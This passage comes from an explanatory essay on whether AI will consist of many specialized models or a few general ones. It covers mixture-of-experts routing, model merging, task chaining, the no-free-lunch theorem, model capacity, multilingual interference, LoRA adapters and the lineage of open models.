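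The owner should keep the copies separate if merging them loses much of what they learned. If one model can learn everything both copies learned, separate versions produce no more in total than the shared model, which can also switch between tasks when demand changes. Separate versions also aren't scarce in the way human experts are, because the owner can run as many copies of each as the available chips allow.

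Some people expect the benefits of sharing knowledge between AI systems to outweigh those of specialization. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that people underestimate the collective advantages of AI workers, which firms could copy, distil and merge. Artificial Intelligence Monaco, summarizing an interview with the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, reports that he envisions a system that combines knowledge from millions of copies working in thousands of jobs. According to the same summary, he also expects competition to push AI companies into different niches, with learning systems developing differently depending on where they start work.

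How easily copies of an AI system can share skills depends on how they store what they learn. A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's essay considered three possibilities. If each copy updates its own weights, the copies may become incompatible, and the only simple way to pass on a skill would be to clone the whole copy that has it. If copies keep their experience as text in a very long context window, they could exchange the relevant passages, but another copy might interpret them differently. If they store it in some other numerical form, a single skill might be hard to separate from the rest. The commenter still expected AI systems to share skills much better than people do.

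Merging is less certain to work for copies that have learned separately for a long time, because the theory behind Wang and colleagues' formula describes models whose weights are still close to the base model's. A developer could instead train one model on records of what all the copies did. This avoids averaging the weights, but the new training can make the model worse at what it learned before. Sutton calls this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, "totally curable".

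A technical fix would not give the developer access to every customer's records. A hospital might let its copy of a model learn from patients but forbid the developer to collect the records or the changed weights. Over the years, that copy could become a specialist in the hospital's patients and procedures, even though it started from the same model that competing hospitals use.

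## Division of labour inside one AI system

Parts of a single model can do different work, and so can identical copies with different instructions. Specialization therefore doesn't always require different versions of a model, though a hospital's copy may come to differ from every other copy.

### How a mixture of experts works

A transformer processes text in layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer contains a large network that processes every token. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a gate that chooses among them. The layer handles each token as follows:

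1. The gate gives each expert a score, which it calculates from the list of numbers that represents the token.
2. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. It turns the remaining scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their shares.

For a token *x* and *n* experts, the output is

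*y* = *g*<sub>1</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *g*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … + *g*<sub>n</sub>*E*<sub>n</sub>(*x*)

where *E*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*<sub>i</sub> is its share, which is zero for every expert the layer skips. In the version that Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used to build models with thousands of experts, the share of a chosen expert with score *s*<sub>i</sub> is *e*<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> divided by the sum of the same expression for all the chosen experts.

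Suppose a layer has four experts, and its gate gives them scores of 1, 3, 2 and 0 and keeps the two with the highest scores. The second expert gets a share of 0.73 and the third gets 0.27. If their outputs are 10 and 20, the layer's output is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7. In a real model, each output is a list of thousands of numbers, and the next layer has its own gate and experts. The gate is also called a router. It chooses parts of one model for each token, whereas the router in ChatGPT chose a whole model for each request.

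DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 284 billion weights but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). At two operations per weight used, it needs about 26 billion operations per token, compared with 568 billion if it used all its weights.

This weakens the argument that specialists are cheaper to run. A specialist with 7 billion weights needs 14 billion operations per token. That is a fortieth of what a general model with 284 billion active weights would need, but more than half of what DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs.

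The saving is smaller for a company that runs the model itself, because the chips still have to hold all 284 billion weights in memory. The chips also work efficiently only if each expert has many tokens to process at once. If a layer with 256 experts uses 4 per token, a batch of 1,000 tokens gives each expert only about 16 on average. This adds to the advantage large providers already get from batching requests.

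### What the experts specialize in

Shazeer and colleagues found that one expert in a translation model responded to words about research and innovation, another to words such as "rapid" and "swift", and a third to the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a central role". These specialties are much odder than the division into fields such as medicine and law that the word "expert" suggests.

Nobody assigns these jobs; the experts start with the same design and become different through training, much as Smith thought the philosopher and the porter did. But practice alone does not produce a good division of labour. Shazeer and colleagues found that the gate tends to send more work to a few experts, which then learn faster and get even more of it. In one test, the busiest expert handled almost 18 times the average load. Adding a penalty for uneven use cut this to about 1.1 times the average and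 also made the model better at predicting text.

Later studies disagree about what experts do, but most reject a simple division by subject. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to describe hundreds of experts and concluded that experts do small, specific tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that a typical expert has several unrelated jobs. For each expert in gpt-oss-20b, they found the 20 features of the text that best predicted when the gate would choose it, then grouped them by meaning. The features fell into 11 groups on average, compared with one if each expert had a single subject and about 17 if the features were random.

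The penalty for uneven use may partly explain this. Suppose a model trains on a small batch that is mostly medical text. If the gate sent all the medical text to a medical expert, the other experts would receive little text and the penalty would be high. The gate therefore learns to spread medical text across many experts.

Some experts are also used for almost every subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested three fairly small models on questions from nine fields, including mathematics, law and biology. In the layers they examined most closely, between two and five experts received 30 to 70 percent of the gate's total weight, whatever the field. These experts responded to question words and common words such as "the", while technical terms were spread over many others. When the team switched off this core group in a single layer of one model, accuracy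 fell from 39 percent to between 3 and 12 percent, depending on the layer. They did not systematically compare this with switching off other experts, so the test shows that the core group matters, but not how its importance compares with that of other experts.

Subjects do matter at a finer scale. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied neurons, the small units that make up each expert. In six models, they identified the 6.25 percent of neurons that contributed most to processing texts in a field such as medicine, mathematics or programming. Two samples of text from the same field shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples from different fields. The neurons for each field were spread over experts that also processed text from other fields, although the gate tended to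 favour experts with many neurons for the field of the text. This could explain why some researchers find experts for particular subjects and others don't.

In some layers, the subject of a text can't affect which experts process a token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes early layers where a fixed rule assigns each token to experts based only on the token's identity. If "cell" is a single token, these layers send it to the same experts in a biology textbook as in a report on prisons.

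### Drexler's evidence from 2017

In 2019, Drexler cited the translation network that Shazeer and colleagues built. Its parts, called experts, specialized, and later research confirms that experts differ. But Drexler also wrote that the incentives for such specialization "can only grow as tasks become wider in scope", and he used this to support his view that broad systems coordinate narrower ones.

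A separate experiment in the same 2017 paper supports the opposite conclusion. Google had trained twelve translation models, one for each language pair and direction (such as French to English), and a single ordinary model on all twelve pairs, which scored lower than the separate models on every pair. Shazeer and colleagues then trained one mixture of experts on the same combined data. The mixture beat the separate models on eight of the twelve pairs, including all six translations into English, while using about half as much computation per token.

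The comparison was uneven because the mixture of experts had 8.7 billion weights, while the twelve separate models had about 3.3 billion in total. A stricter test would compare it with twelve separate mixtures of experts. Still, the experiment shows how internal specialization can help a broad model replace narrow ones. Specialization lets the model store more knowledge without increasing the computation needed to process every token.

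The experts in such a model also could not easily become separate services of the kind Drexler describes. An expert that handles brackets and a few unrelated topics has no obvious use to a customer, and it can't process a request or produce an answer without the rest of the network. A developer who wanted to extract a medical specialist would have to collect neurons from many experts.

### Copies of one model in different roles

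A scaffold can divide work among copies of one model. For example, one copy plans a job, several others each do part of it, and another checks the result. The copies have the same weights but different instructions, tools and files.

Telling one copy that it is a lawyer and another that it is an accountant gives neither new professional knowledge. Like the two copies of system A, they have no comparative advantage over each other unless their tools or files differ.

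Several copies of a model can also finish a task sooner than one, and each has its own context window. Suppose a company wants answers from five files of 100,000 tokens each, using a model that compares every token with all earlier ones. One copy reading all five files would make about 125 billion comparisons in each layer, while five copies reading one file each would make about 25 billion in total. If each copy then returns a 2,000-token summary, the copy in charge reads only 10,000 tokens.

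But the summaries may leave out something important. If a contract in the first file promises a payment and a letter in the fourth cancels it, the copies reading those files may not realize that the two documents are related. The copy in charge can ask follow-up questions, but only if it suspects something is missing. Ngo had the same worry about dividing up the work of writing an essay.

A fair test of a team also has to give a single copy as much computation as the team. If the team uses five times as many tokens as one copy, the single copy should be allowed to think longer or try the problem several times. Otherwise the team may win because of the extra computation rather than the division of labour. Medprompt, for instance, uses extra computation without specialized roles by taking a vote among five answers from GPT-4.

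The benefit of such voting depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose three copies are each right 80 percent of the time. The majority is right about 90 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80 percent if they always fail on the same questions. Copies with identical weights probably share many of their mistakes, so a team of different models could do better even if each is no better on average. Lu and colleagues' research on routing suggests that models have different strengths. But a weak model can make a mixed team less accurate, and someone has to decide which answer to trust when the models disagree.

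### Why better AI can reduce the division of labour

Dividing a job also means handing work from one worker to another. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build an economic model of these hand-offs in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In the model, a firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps and decides which steps people do, which AI does, and how to combine them into jobs. Narrow jobs let the firm train each worker in fewer skills, but every hand-off between workers takes time.

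Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist could have an AI system do the three middle steps one at a time, checking each result, or have it do all three and check only the finished draft. They call a sequence of steps that the AI system completes without checks in between an AI chain. Adding a step to a chain doesn't add a check, but it makes the whole chain more likely to fail.

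Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each request to the AI system takes 20 minutes of the data scientist's time, mostly to check the result. If the result is wrong, the data scientist notices and tries again. The AI system fetches the data correctly 80 percent of the time and gets the analysis and report both right 80 percent of the time. The data scientist can fetch the data by hand in 15 minutes.

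| Who does the three middle steps | Expected time for the data scientist |
|---|---|
| AI, with a separate check of the data | 25 + 25 = 50 minutes |
| The data scientist fetches the data, and AI does the rest | 15 + 25 = 40 minutes |
| AI, in one chain | 20 / (0.8 × 0.8) = about 31 minutes |

The whole sequence takes the least time when the AI system fetches the data, because this avoids a separate check. This is true even though the data scientist would need only 15 minutes for that step, compared with an expected 25 with AI. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the usual logic of comparative advantage can fail, because the best division of work depends on the total time for the sequence rather than on who is relatively better at each step.

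More reliable AI makes longer chains worthwhile. The next table applies the same reasoning to a ten-step job, again with 20 minutes per attempt. It shows the expected minutes a worker spends, depending on how many steps the AI system does between checks.

| Success rate per step | Check after every step | Check after every 2 steps | Check after every 5 steps | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
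| 70% | 286 | 204 | 238 | 708 |
| 80% | 250 | 156 | 122 | 186 |
| 90% | 222 | 123 | 68 | 57 |
| 99% | 202 | 102 | 42 | 22 |

At a success rate of 70 percent, the best of these four options is to check after every two steps. At 80 percent it is to check after every five, and at 90 percent or above, only at the end. Small improvements can therefore have little effect until they make a different arrangement worthwhile, and then the organization of the work can change suddenly. Demirer and colleagues expect whole firms to change in the same way. A firm that employed several highly skilled specialists might give most of their steps to AI and hire one person, perhaps with less skill, to oversee the result.

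The researchers also looked for chains in data on real occupations and on how people use Anthropic's AI models. Steps done by AI tended to be next to each other. AI did a smaller share of the work in occupations where the steps that suited it were scattered, as in tutoring, where preparing material alternates with responding to the student. AI was more likely to do the same kind of step in occupations where it did the neighbouring steps. These patterns fit the theory, but a language model produced the order of steps for each occupation, so errors in that order could affect the results.

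The hand-offs in this theory are between people. A chain could in principle pass through several AI systems, but hand-offs between them can fail too. Suppose a specialist model fetches the data and a general model does the rest, and the transfer fails one time in ten because the specialist misinterprets the request or returns the wrong format. If the general model could fetch the data itself 80 percent of the time, the specialist would have to succeed about 89 percent of the time to match it, so a specialist that is only slightly better would make the job slower.

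This doesn't rule out specialists where the difference in ability is large and the hand-off is simple, as when a general model uses ESMFold2 to predict a protein structure. The theory is a stronger argument against separate AI systems for planning, research and writing, where each step depends on details of the others that are hard to pass on.

### Which kinds of "many" this produces

An AI system can divide its work among thousands of specialized parts without increasing most of the counts that matter for a multipolar world.

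| Arrangement | Running copies | Sets of weights | Lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture of experts answers a request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One copy directs five others with the same weights | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| A general model directs two fine-tuned versions of itself | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Three separately trained models work as a team | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A mixture of experts can run as a single copy, although that copy may be spread over many chips. Copies in different roles count as many systems only if each running copy counts as one. The last two arrangements divide labour among separate models. A single company could own everything in any of the four rows.

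## Whether one model can hold every skill

A mixture of experts, like every model, has a limited number of weights, however it divides its work. Some researchers conclude that specialization must return as AI systems become more capable, because a model that covers everything has less capacity for each task.

### The argument from limited resources

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, make the fullest case for this view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They compare two systems with the same limited energy. One uses it to learn a finite set of tasks, while the other spreads it over infinitely many, so the energy for each task approaches zero. They see a similar pattern in biology, where a species that can live in many environments never has the ideal traits for any one of them. They doubt that an AI system asked to "fold proteins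 and fold laundry" could match a specialist such as AlphaFold at proteins.

The argument is weaker if the number of useful tasks is large but finite. With 10,000 tasks, each task's share of the energy doesn't approach zero, and anything the model learns for several tasks at once counts towards all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues also make an exception for a model that specializes internally, as a mixture of experts does, so one model could still do everything.

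Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal for AI research also leaves some room for general models. They want systems that can learn any useful task better than people can, and they would judge a system by how fast it learns new ones. A general base model that developers can quickly fine-tune might do well on that test, although the researchers expect success to require several kinds of model.

LeCun said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people only seem general to themselves, and gave their weakness at chess as an example. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*). Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning, but he thought LeCun had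 confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every computable environment. In his view, brains and foundation models are approximately Turing machines, so they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that time, memory and attention are always limited, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides could be right, but that wouldn't settle how many AI models people will need. A universal system can still be far too slow, as Llama 4 was when it imitated a simple computer. A system that fails at almost all possible problems might still solve all the ones people care about.

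### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their argument with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in a 1997 paper. It states that no optimization method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) credits a similar theorem about learning from examples to Wolpert (1996) and Schaffer (1994). That theorem applies to problems with two possible labels, such as "spam" and "not spam", and states that every learner gets 50 percent of the unseen examples right when averaged over all possible ways of labelling them.

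Suppose a learner has seen two emails, both spam, and has to label two more. The correct labels could be any of four combinations. The table shows the percentage of labels each of three learners would get right.

| Correct labels | Learner predicts spam for both | Learner predicts not spam for both | Learner predicts spam, then not spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, spam | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Spam, not spam | 50 | 50 | 100 |
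| Not spam, spam | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Not spam, not spam | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

After two spam emails, predicting more spam works no better on average than predicting the opposite. Each unseen email is spam in exactly half of the combinations, so any guess about it is right half the time. The result is the same for a million emails.

The theorem doesn't favor specialists, because a specialized spam filter also averages 50 percent accuracy. A learner can do better only if some combinations are more likely than others and its assumptions fit the likely ones. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument for many specialists also depends on different useful tasks requiring different assumptions.

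Goldblum and colleagues argue that real tasks have much more in common than this. They measure how regular data are by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Labeling 1,000 emails by coin toss gives a string of 1,000 bits. The chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string could produce it is at most 2<sup>−19</sup>, or about 1 in 500,000. If the labels instead depend only on whether an email contains the word "prize", a very short program can compute them from the emails. The theorem gives every possible string of labels equal weight, and nearly all of them are as irregular as coin tosses, which real data rarely are.

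The team also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, rearranged them as images, and trained computer vision networks on them. These networks favored the correct labels over random ones, even though the data had nothing to do with pictures. Even with random weights, language models favored simple sequences of numbers over complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can handle a wide range of problems.

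Like Sutton's bitter lesson, that conclusion is about methods of learning and doesn't show that one set of weights should do everything. The remaining argument for specialists, which Hassabis accepted, is that a finite model has limited capacity and tasks may compete for it. How much this matters depends on how much capacity the model has and how badly its tasks interfere.

### How much a trillion weights could store

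Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of small transformers by training them on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored them. The researchers used larger and larger sets of strings until the number of bits each model stored stopped rising. The limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83.

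Other experiments produced lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, the small sets of weights that developers often add to a model to fine-tune it, and found at least 2 bits per weight for one model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight for small transformers that memorized random labels.

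To express these figures in books, suppose that a book has 600,000 characters and that good compression reduces it to 1 bit per character. Suppose also that the estimates hold for a model with a trillion weights and that the model can use all its capacity for storage.

| Bits per weight | Capacity of a trillion weights | Number of books |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 450 gigabytes | 6 million |
| 2 | 250 gigabytes | 3.3 million |
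| 0.8 | 100 gigabytes | 1.3 million |

If every occupation needed 1,000 books of knowledge that no other occupation used, the model could hold the knowledge for 1,300 to 6,000 occupations. That is roughly as many as the thousands of specialist trades Becker and Murphy found in a small city's phone book.

This is only a rough guide, because the largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities had about 7 million weights, and the calculation extends their result to a model almost 150,000 times as large. Storing a book is also different from being able to use what it teaches. Some collections of facts also need a lot of room. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

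But a model can look up facts in a database instead of memorizing them, and developers already train models on far more text than the models could store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. If a token has four characters, this model could store about 0.05 percent of its training text. They found that when the data exceed a model's capacity, the model starts to memorize less about particular texts and learn more general patterns. A pattern can help with many tasks, so counting books probably underestimates how many skills fit into one model.

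### Many languages in one model

A model may have enough capacity for two tasks and still learn them less well together than separately, a problem called negative transfer. Researchers have studied it most closely in languages. They use the term "curse of multilinguality" when adding languages to a model makes it worse at the ones it already covers.

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights. In one set, they trained models on two languages in equal amounts and compared them with models trained on one. On average, the two languages interfered with each other, though less if they shared a script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. One language could also help another without being helped in return.

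To predict the effect of adding languages, Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula for a model's error on text in one language:

error = *L* + *A* *K*<sup>0.11</sup> / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* *K*<sup>−0.04</sup> / *D*<sup>β</sup>

where *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of weights and *D* the amount of training text in that language. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The exponent 0.11 is positive because additional languages compete for the model's weights. The exponent −0.04 is negative because text in other languages partly makes up for missing text in this one.

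They calculate that a developer who wants to cover four times as many languages equally well needs 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the text. The table extends this calculation to more languages. All figures are multiples of what a single-language model needs.

| Languages | Weights in one shared model | Total training text | Computation to train the shared model | Computation to train separate models |
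|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 14.7 | 16 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 28 | 87 | 100 |

By this formula, a shared model for 100 languages takes slightly less computation to train than 100 separate ones. It also needs 28 percent as much text per language, which is a big advantage for languages with little text. But it has about three times as many weights as a model for one language, so producing each token takes about three times as much computation. This supports the forecast that specialists would need less computation to run, but not that they would need less to train.

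*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) reports much less interference. The researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on a fixed amount of English and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural shares of the text, the error on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages got a larger share, the error rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. The researchers attribute the "curse of multilinguality" to limited capacity and noisy text rather than the number of languages. However, the test with natural shares was easy because the rarest languages add very little text.

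A mixture of experts can reduce the interference. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) expanded the training of several models from 12 to 200 languages and compared their errors on the original 12 after the same amount of text in each. The error rose by 0.080 in ordinary models but by only 0.014 in models with 32 experts per layer, 83 percent less. Both kinds of model used about the same number of weights for each token. The largest model used only about 590 million, so the effect could differ in a frontier model.

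Averages can also hide individual losses, as they can with Stein's method. Dag and colleagues estimated that expanding a mixture of experts from 50 to 200 languages without raising its average error on the original 50 would take 1.92 times the training computation. Even so, 32 of the 50 languages would be worse off than before. Restoring all 50 to their earlier performance would take 2.32 times the computation. Speakers of the 32 languages would have a reason to want a separate model, even if the shared one performed as well as before on average.

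### Rare tasks and conflicting updates

To learn from an example, a network calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. If two tasks require opposite changes to the same weights, progress on one can undo progress on the other. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains why small models then tend to neglect rare tasks. In the paper's simplified theory, the value of a feature is the share of examples that come from its task, multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. A network with room for *N* features ends up with the *N* most valuable ones.

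Suppose 95 percent of the examples come from a common task and 5 percent from a rare one. For each task, the best feature reduces the error by 1 unit and the next four by 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Across all examples, the common task's features then reduce the average error by about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the rare task's best feature reduces it by 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing lasting about the rare task, but one with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

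The small network learns from a rare example, but common examples soon overwrite what it has learned. A larger network already does the common task well, so common examples change it very little and what it learns from rare ones can accumulate.

Huang and colleagues tested this theory on language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights by mixing made-up tasks, such as comparing arbitrary symbols, into ordinary text. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. The researchers also measured how much the changes caused by ordinary text overlapped with the changes the comparison task required. The cosine similarity between them was 0.10, plus or minus 0.09, for a model with 20 million weights. For one with a billion weights, it averaged almost exactly zero, which they interpret as little or no interference.

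The researchers did not test much larger models, and they point out that showing a model a task more often may be more efficient than making the model bigger. A specialist is the extreme case, since it trains only on its own task. If their explanation is right, the benefit of specialization shrinks as models grow.

### Losses after training on one field

The models in these experiments learned their tasks together, and the larger ones mostly showed less interference. There is less evidence that size helps when developers train a finished model further on one field. In one such case, training on proteins lowered Qwen's score on a general test by 7 points.

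*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) studied such losses in three models, the largest with 7 billion weights. For each task, the researchers identified the 400 components of the model that mattered most. Across 24 pairs of tasks, training on one task tended to damage the other more when the two shared many of these components. Freezing the shared components during training reduced the damage somewhat, which suggests that the overlap was part of the cause.

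*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found stronger interference in a model with 7 billion weights than in one with 1.5 billion. As the models practised mathematics problems, learning to solve some made them less likely to solve others. When both could make many attempts at each problem, the larger model sometimes solved fewer problems than the smaller one. Both were already specialized in mathematics, so having a separate model for each field would not have prevented this interference.

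### Better at equal cost, or worth building

Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to favor the systems that best fit each field. But a specialist may not be worth building, even if it would beat a general model that cost the same.

Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and serves 100 fields equally, so each field's share of the cost is $10 million. A medical model that also cost $1 billion would probably be better at medicine, but its medical customers would have to cover the full cost themselves. They could more easily afford a $10 million medical model, but it might well be worse at medicine than the general model, which has had far more training in skills medicine also requires, such as language and reasoning. The argument from limited resources applies to the $1 billion specialist, but most buyers would be choosing between the $10 million specialist and the general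 model.

Longpre and colleagues compared two ways of making a model with 2 billion weights for a single language. Fine-tuning an existing multilingual model gave better results at first, and training from scratch overtook it only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Bloomberg had more financial text than that for BloombergGPT, but most fields probably have much less. The figures also depend on the multilingual model, and a better one would probably be harder to overtake. The fine-tuned model is also a specialist, so the comparison is evidence against training new lineages, but not against having many sets of weights.

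The improvement also has to be large enough to matter to customers. Few would pay much more for a specialist that makes 19 mistakes per thousand requests when a general model makes 20. In protein-structure prediction, the gap is so large that developers build specialists. Where the gap is small, whether a specialist recovers its cost depends mainly on how many requests it gets and how fast general models improve.

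## How different the fine-tuned versions of a model are

Fine-tuning an existing model usually costs less than training a new one, so thousands of specialist models would probably be built from far fewer base models. How much variety they would add depends on how much fine-tuning changes a model.

### How a small adapter changes a large model

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and each new version takes up as much storage as the original. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. The developer leaves each matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*<sub>0</sub>. The adapted matrix is

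*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (α/*r*) *BA*

where α controls the size of the change. The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*. If *W*<sub>0</sub> has *m* rows and *n* columns, it contains *m* × *n* weights, but the developer trains only *r* × (*m* + *n*) numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical width and uses a rank of 8. The table shows the result for a square matrix of that width.

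| Rank | Numbers to train | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |

Every weight in the matrix can still change, but not independently of the others. At rank 1, all the rows of changes are multiples of a single row. If one row is (2, −1, 3), another can be (4, −2, 6) but not (4, 0, 1).

For GPT-3, low-rank adaptation reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000, to about 17.5 million, and worked about as well as full fine-tuning. At two bytes per parameter, the trained parameters, called an adapter, take up 35 megabytes, while a full copy of the model takes up 350 gigabytes. A company could store 1,000 specialists as one base model plus 35 gigabytes of adapters, instead of 350 terabytes of separate models.

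An adapter this small can't hold much new knowledge. Experiments have found that both adapters and whole models store roughly 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the adapter could store about 58 books, compared with about 580,000 for GPT-3 itself. Nearly all the information in such a specialist therefore comes from its base model.

### The family tree of public models

Developers share models on the website Hugging Face and often say which model they started from. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses these records to connect 685,139 models.

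| Type of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Base model | 61,386 |
| Fine-tuned model | 243,502 |
| Adapter | 270,177 |
| Quantized model (the same weights, stored less precisely) | 124,908 |
| Merged model | 14,455 |

The counts for each type add up to more than the total, so some models seem to count as more than one type. There are about ten derived models for every base model, but most of them descend from a few base models. The largest connected group contains 43.7 percent of the network and includes more than one lineage, because merged models connect families that started separately.

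The number of independent lineages is uncertain because about 1.9 million other models on the site have no usable record of a parent or child. Some of these may have a parent that their developers did not name.

Many derived models also add little variety. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes IBM's Granite 3.1 and 146 models that descend from it. Of the 18 models derived directly from Granite, 13 are quantized versions, which are cheaper to run but weren't trained on anything new.

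New fine-tuned versions are increasingly built on one developer's models. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), the share of new fine-tuned models and adapters based on Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024, then fell to 11 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, but a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counts 151,448. Qwen includes more than 460 models, so two of its derivatives may have different base weights.

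Downloads are less concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) credits each download of an adapted model to the developer of its base model. By 2025, developers outside the top 20 had more than half of the downloads, up from about a fifth. These figures cover image models and other kinds of AI as well as language models.

Wei and colleagues also examined whether adapted models become the starting point for new branches. For each one, they counted the models released in the next 90 days that built only on it (*X*), only on its parent (*Z*) or on both (*Y*), and calculated

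score = (*X* − *Z*) / (*X* + *Y* + *Z*)

The average was −0.53, which means developers mostly kept building on the parent. But the formula tends to give low scores to children of popular models. If a base model has 100 children and each soon has one child of its own, every child is weighed against dozens of siblings and scores close to −1, even though the family is branching.

Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to have descriptions more similar to each other than to the parent's. Developers seem to change models in similar ways, for example by listing fewer languages and keeping English. But the fine-tuned model's listed task differed from its parent's in 23 percent of cases. These comparisons use what developers wrote about their models, not how the models behave.

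### Specialized versions of frontier models

Developers of frontier models also release versions for particular fields, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex for programming and GPT-Rosalind for life-science laboratories. OpenAI keeps the weights of its frontier models private, so outsiders can't calculate how much a version's weights differ from the original model's. The versions may also differ from the original in the permissions and tools that come with them.

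Outsiders can still compare two models' answers, especially when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 and a version of the newer Llama 3.2 that can also read images. Despite this added ability, the two models picked the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

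### Mistakes that unrelated models share

Kim and colleagues found that unrelated models often make the same mistakes, which makes the Llama result weaker evidence for the influence of ancestry. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions.

| | Hugging Face collection | Helm collection |
|---|---|---|
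| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

In the Hugging Face collection, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they had the same developer and 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. In the Helm collection, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy, while sharing a developer added only 2 points.

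The comparison with random answers may overstate how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably also agree on them more often than chance. But tempting answers can't easily explain the most extreme pair. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer who wants independent models can't rely on different names and sellers.

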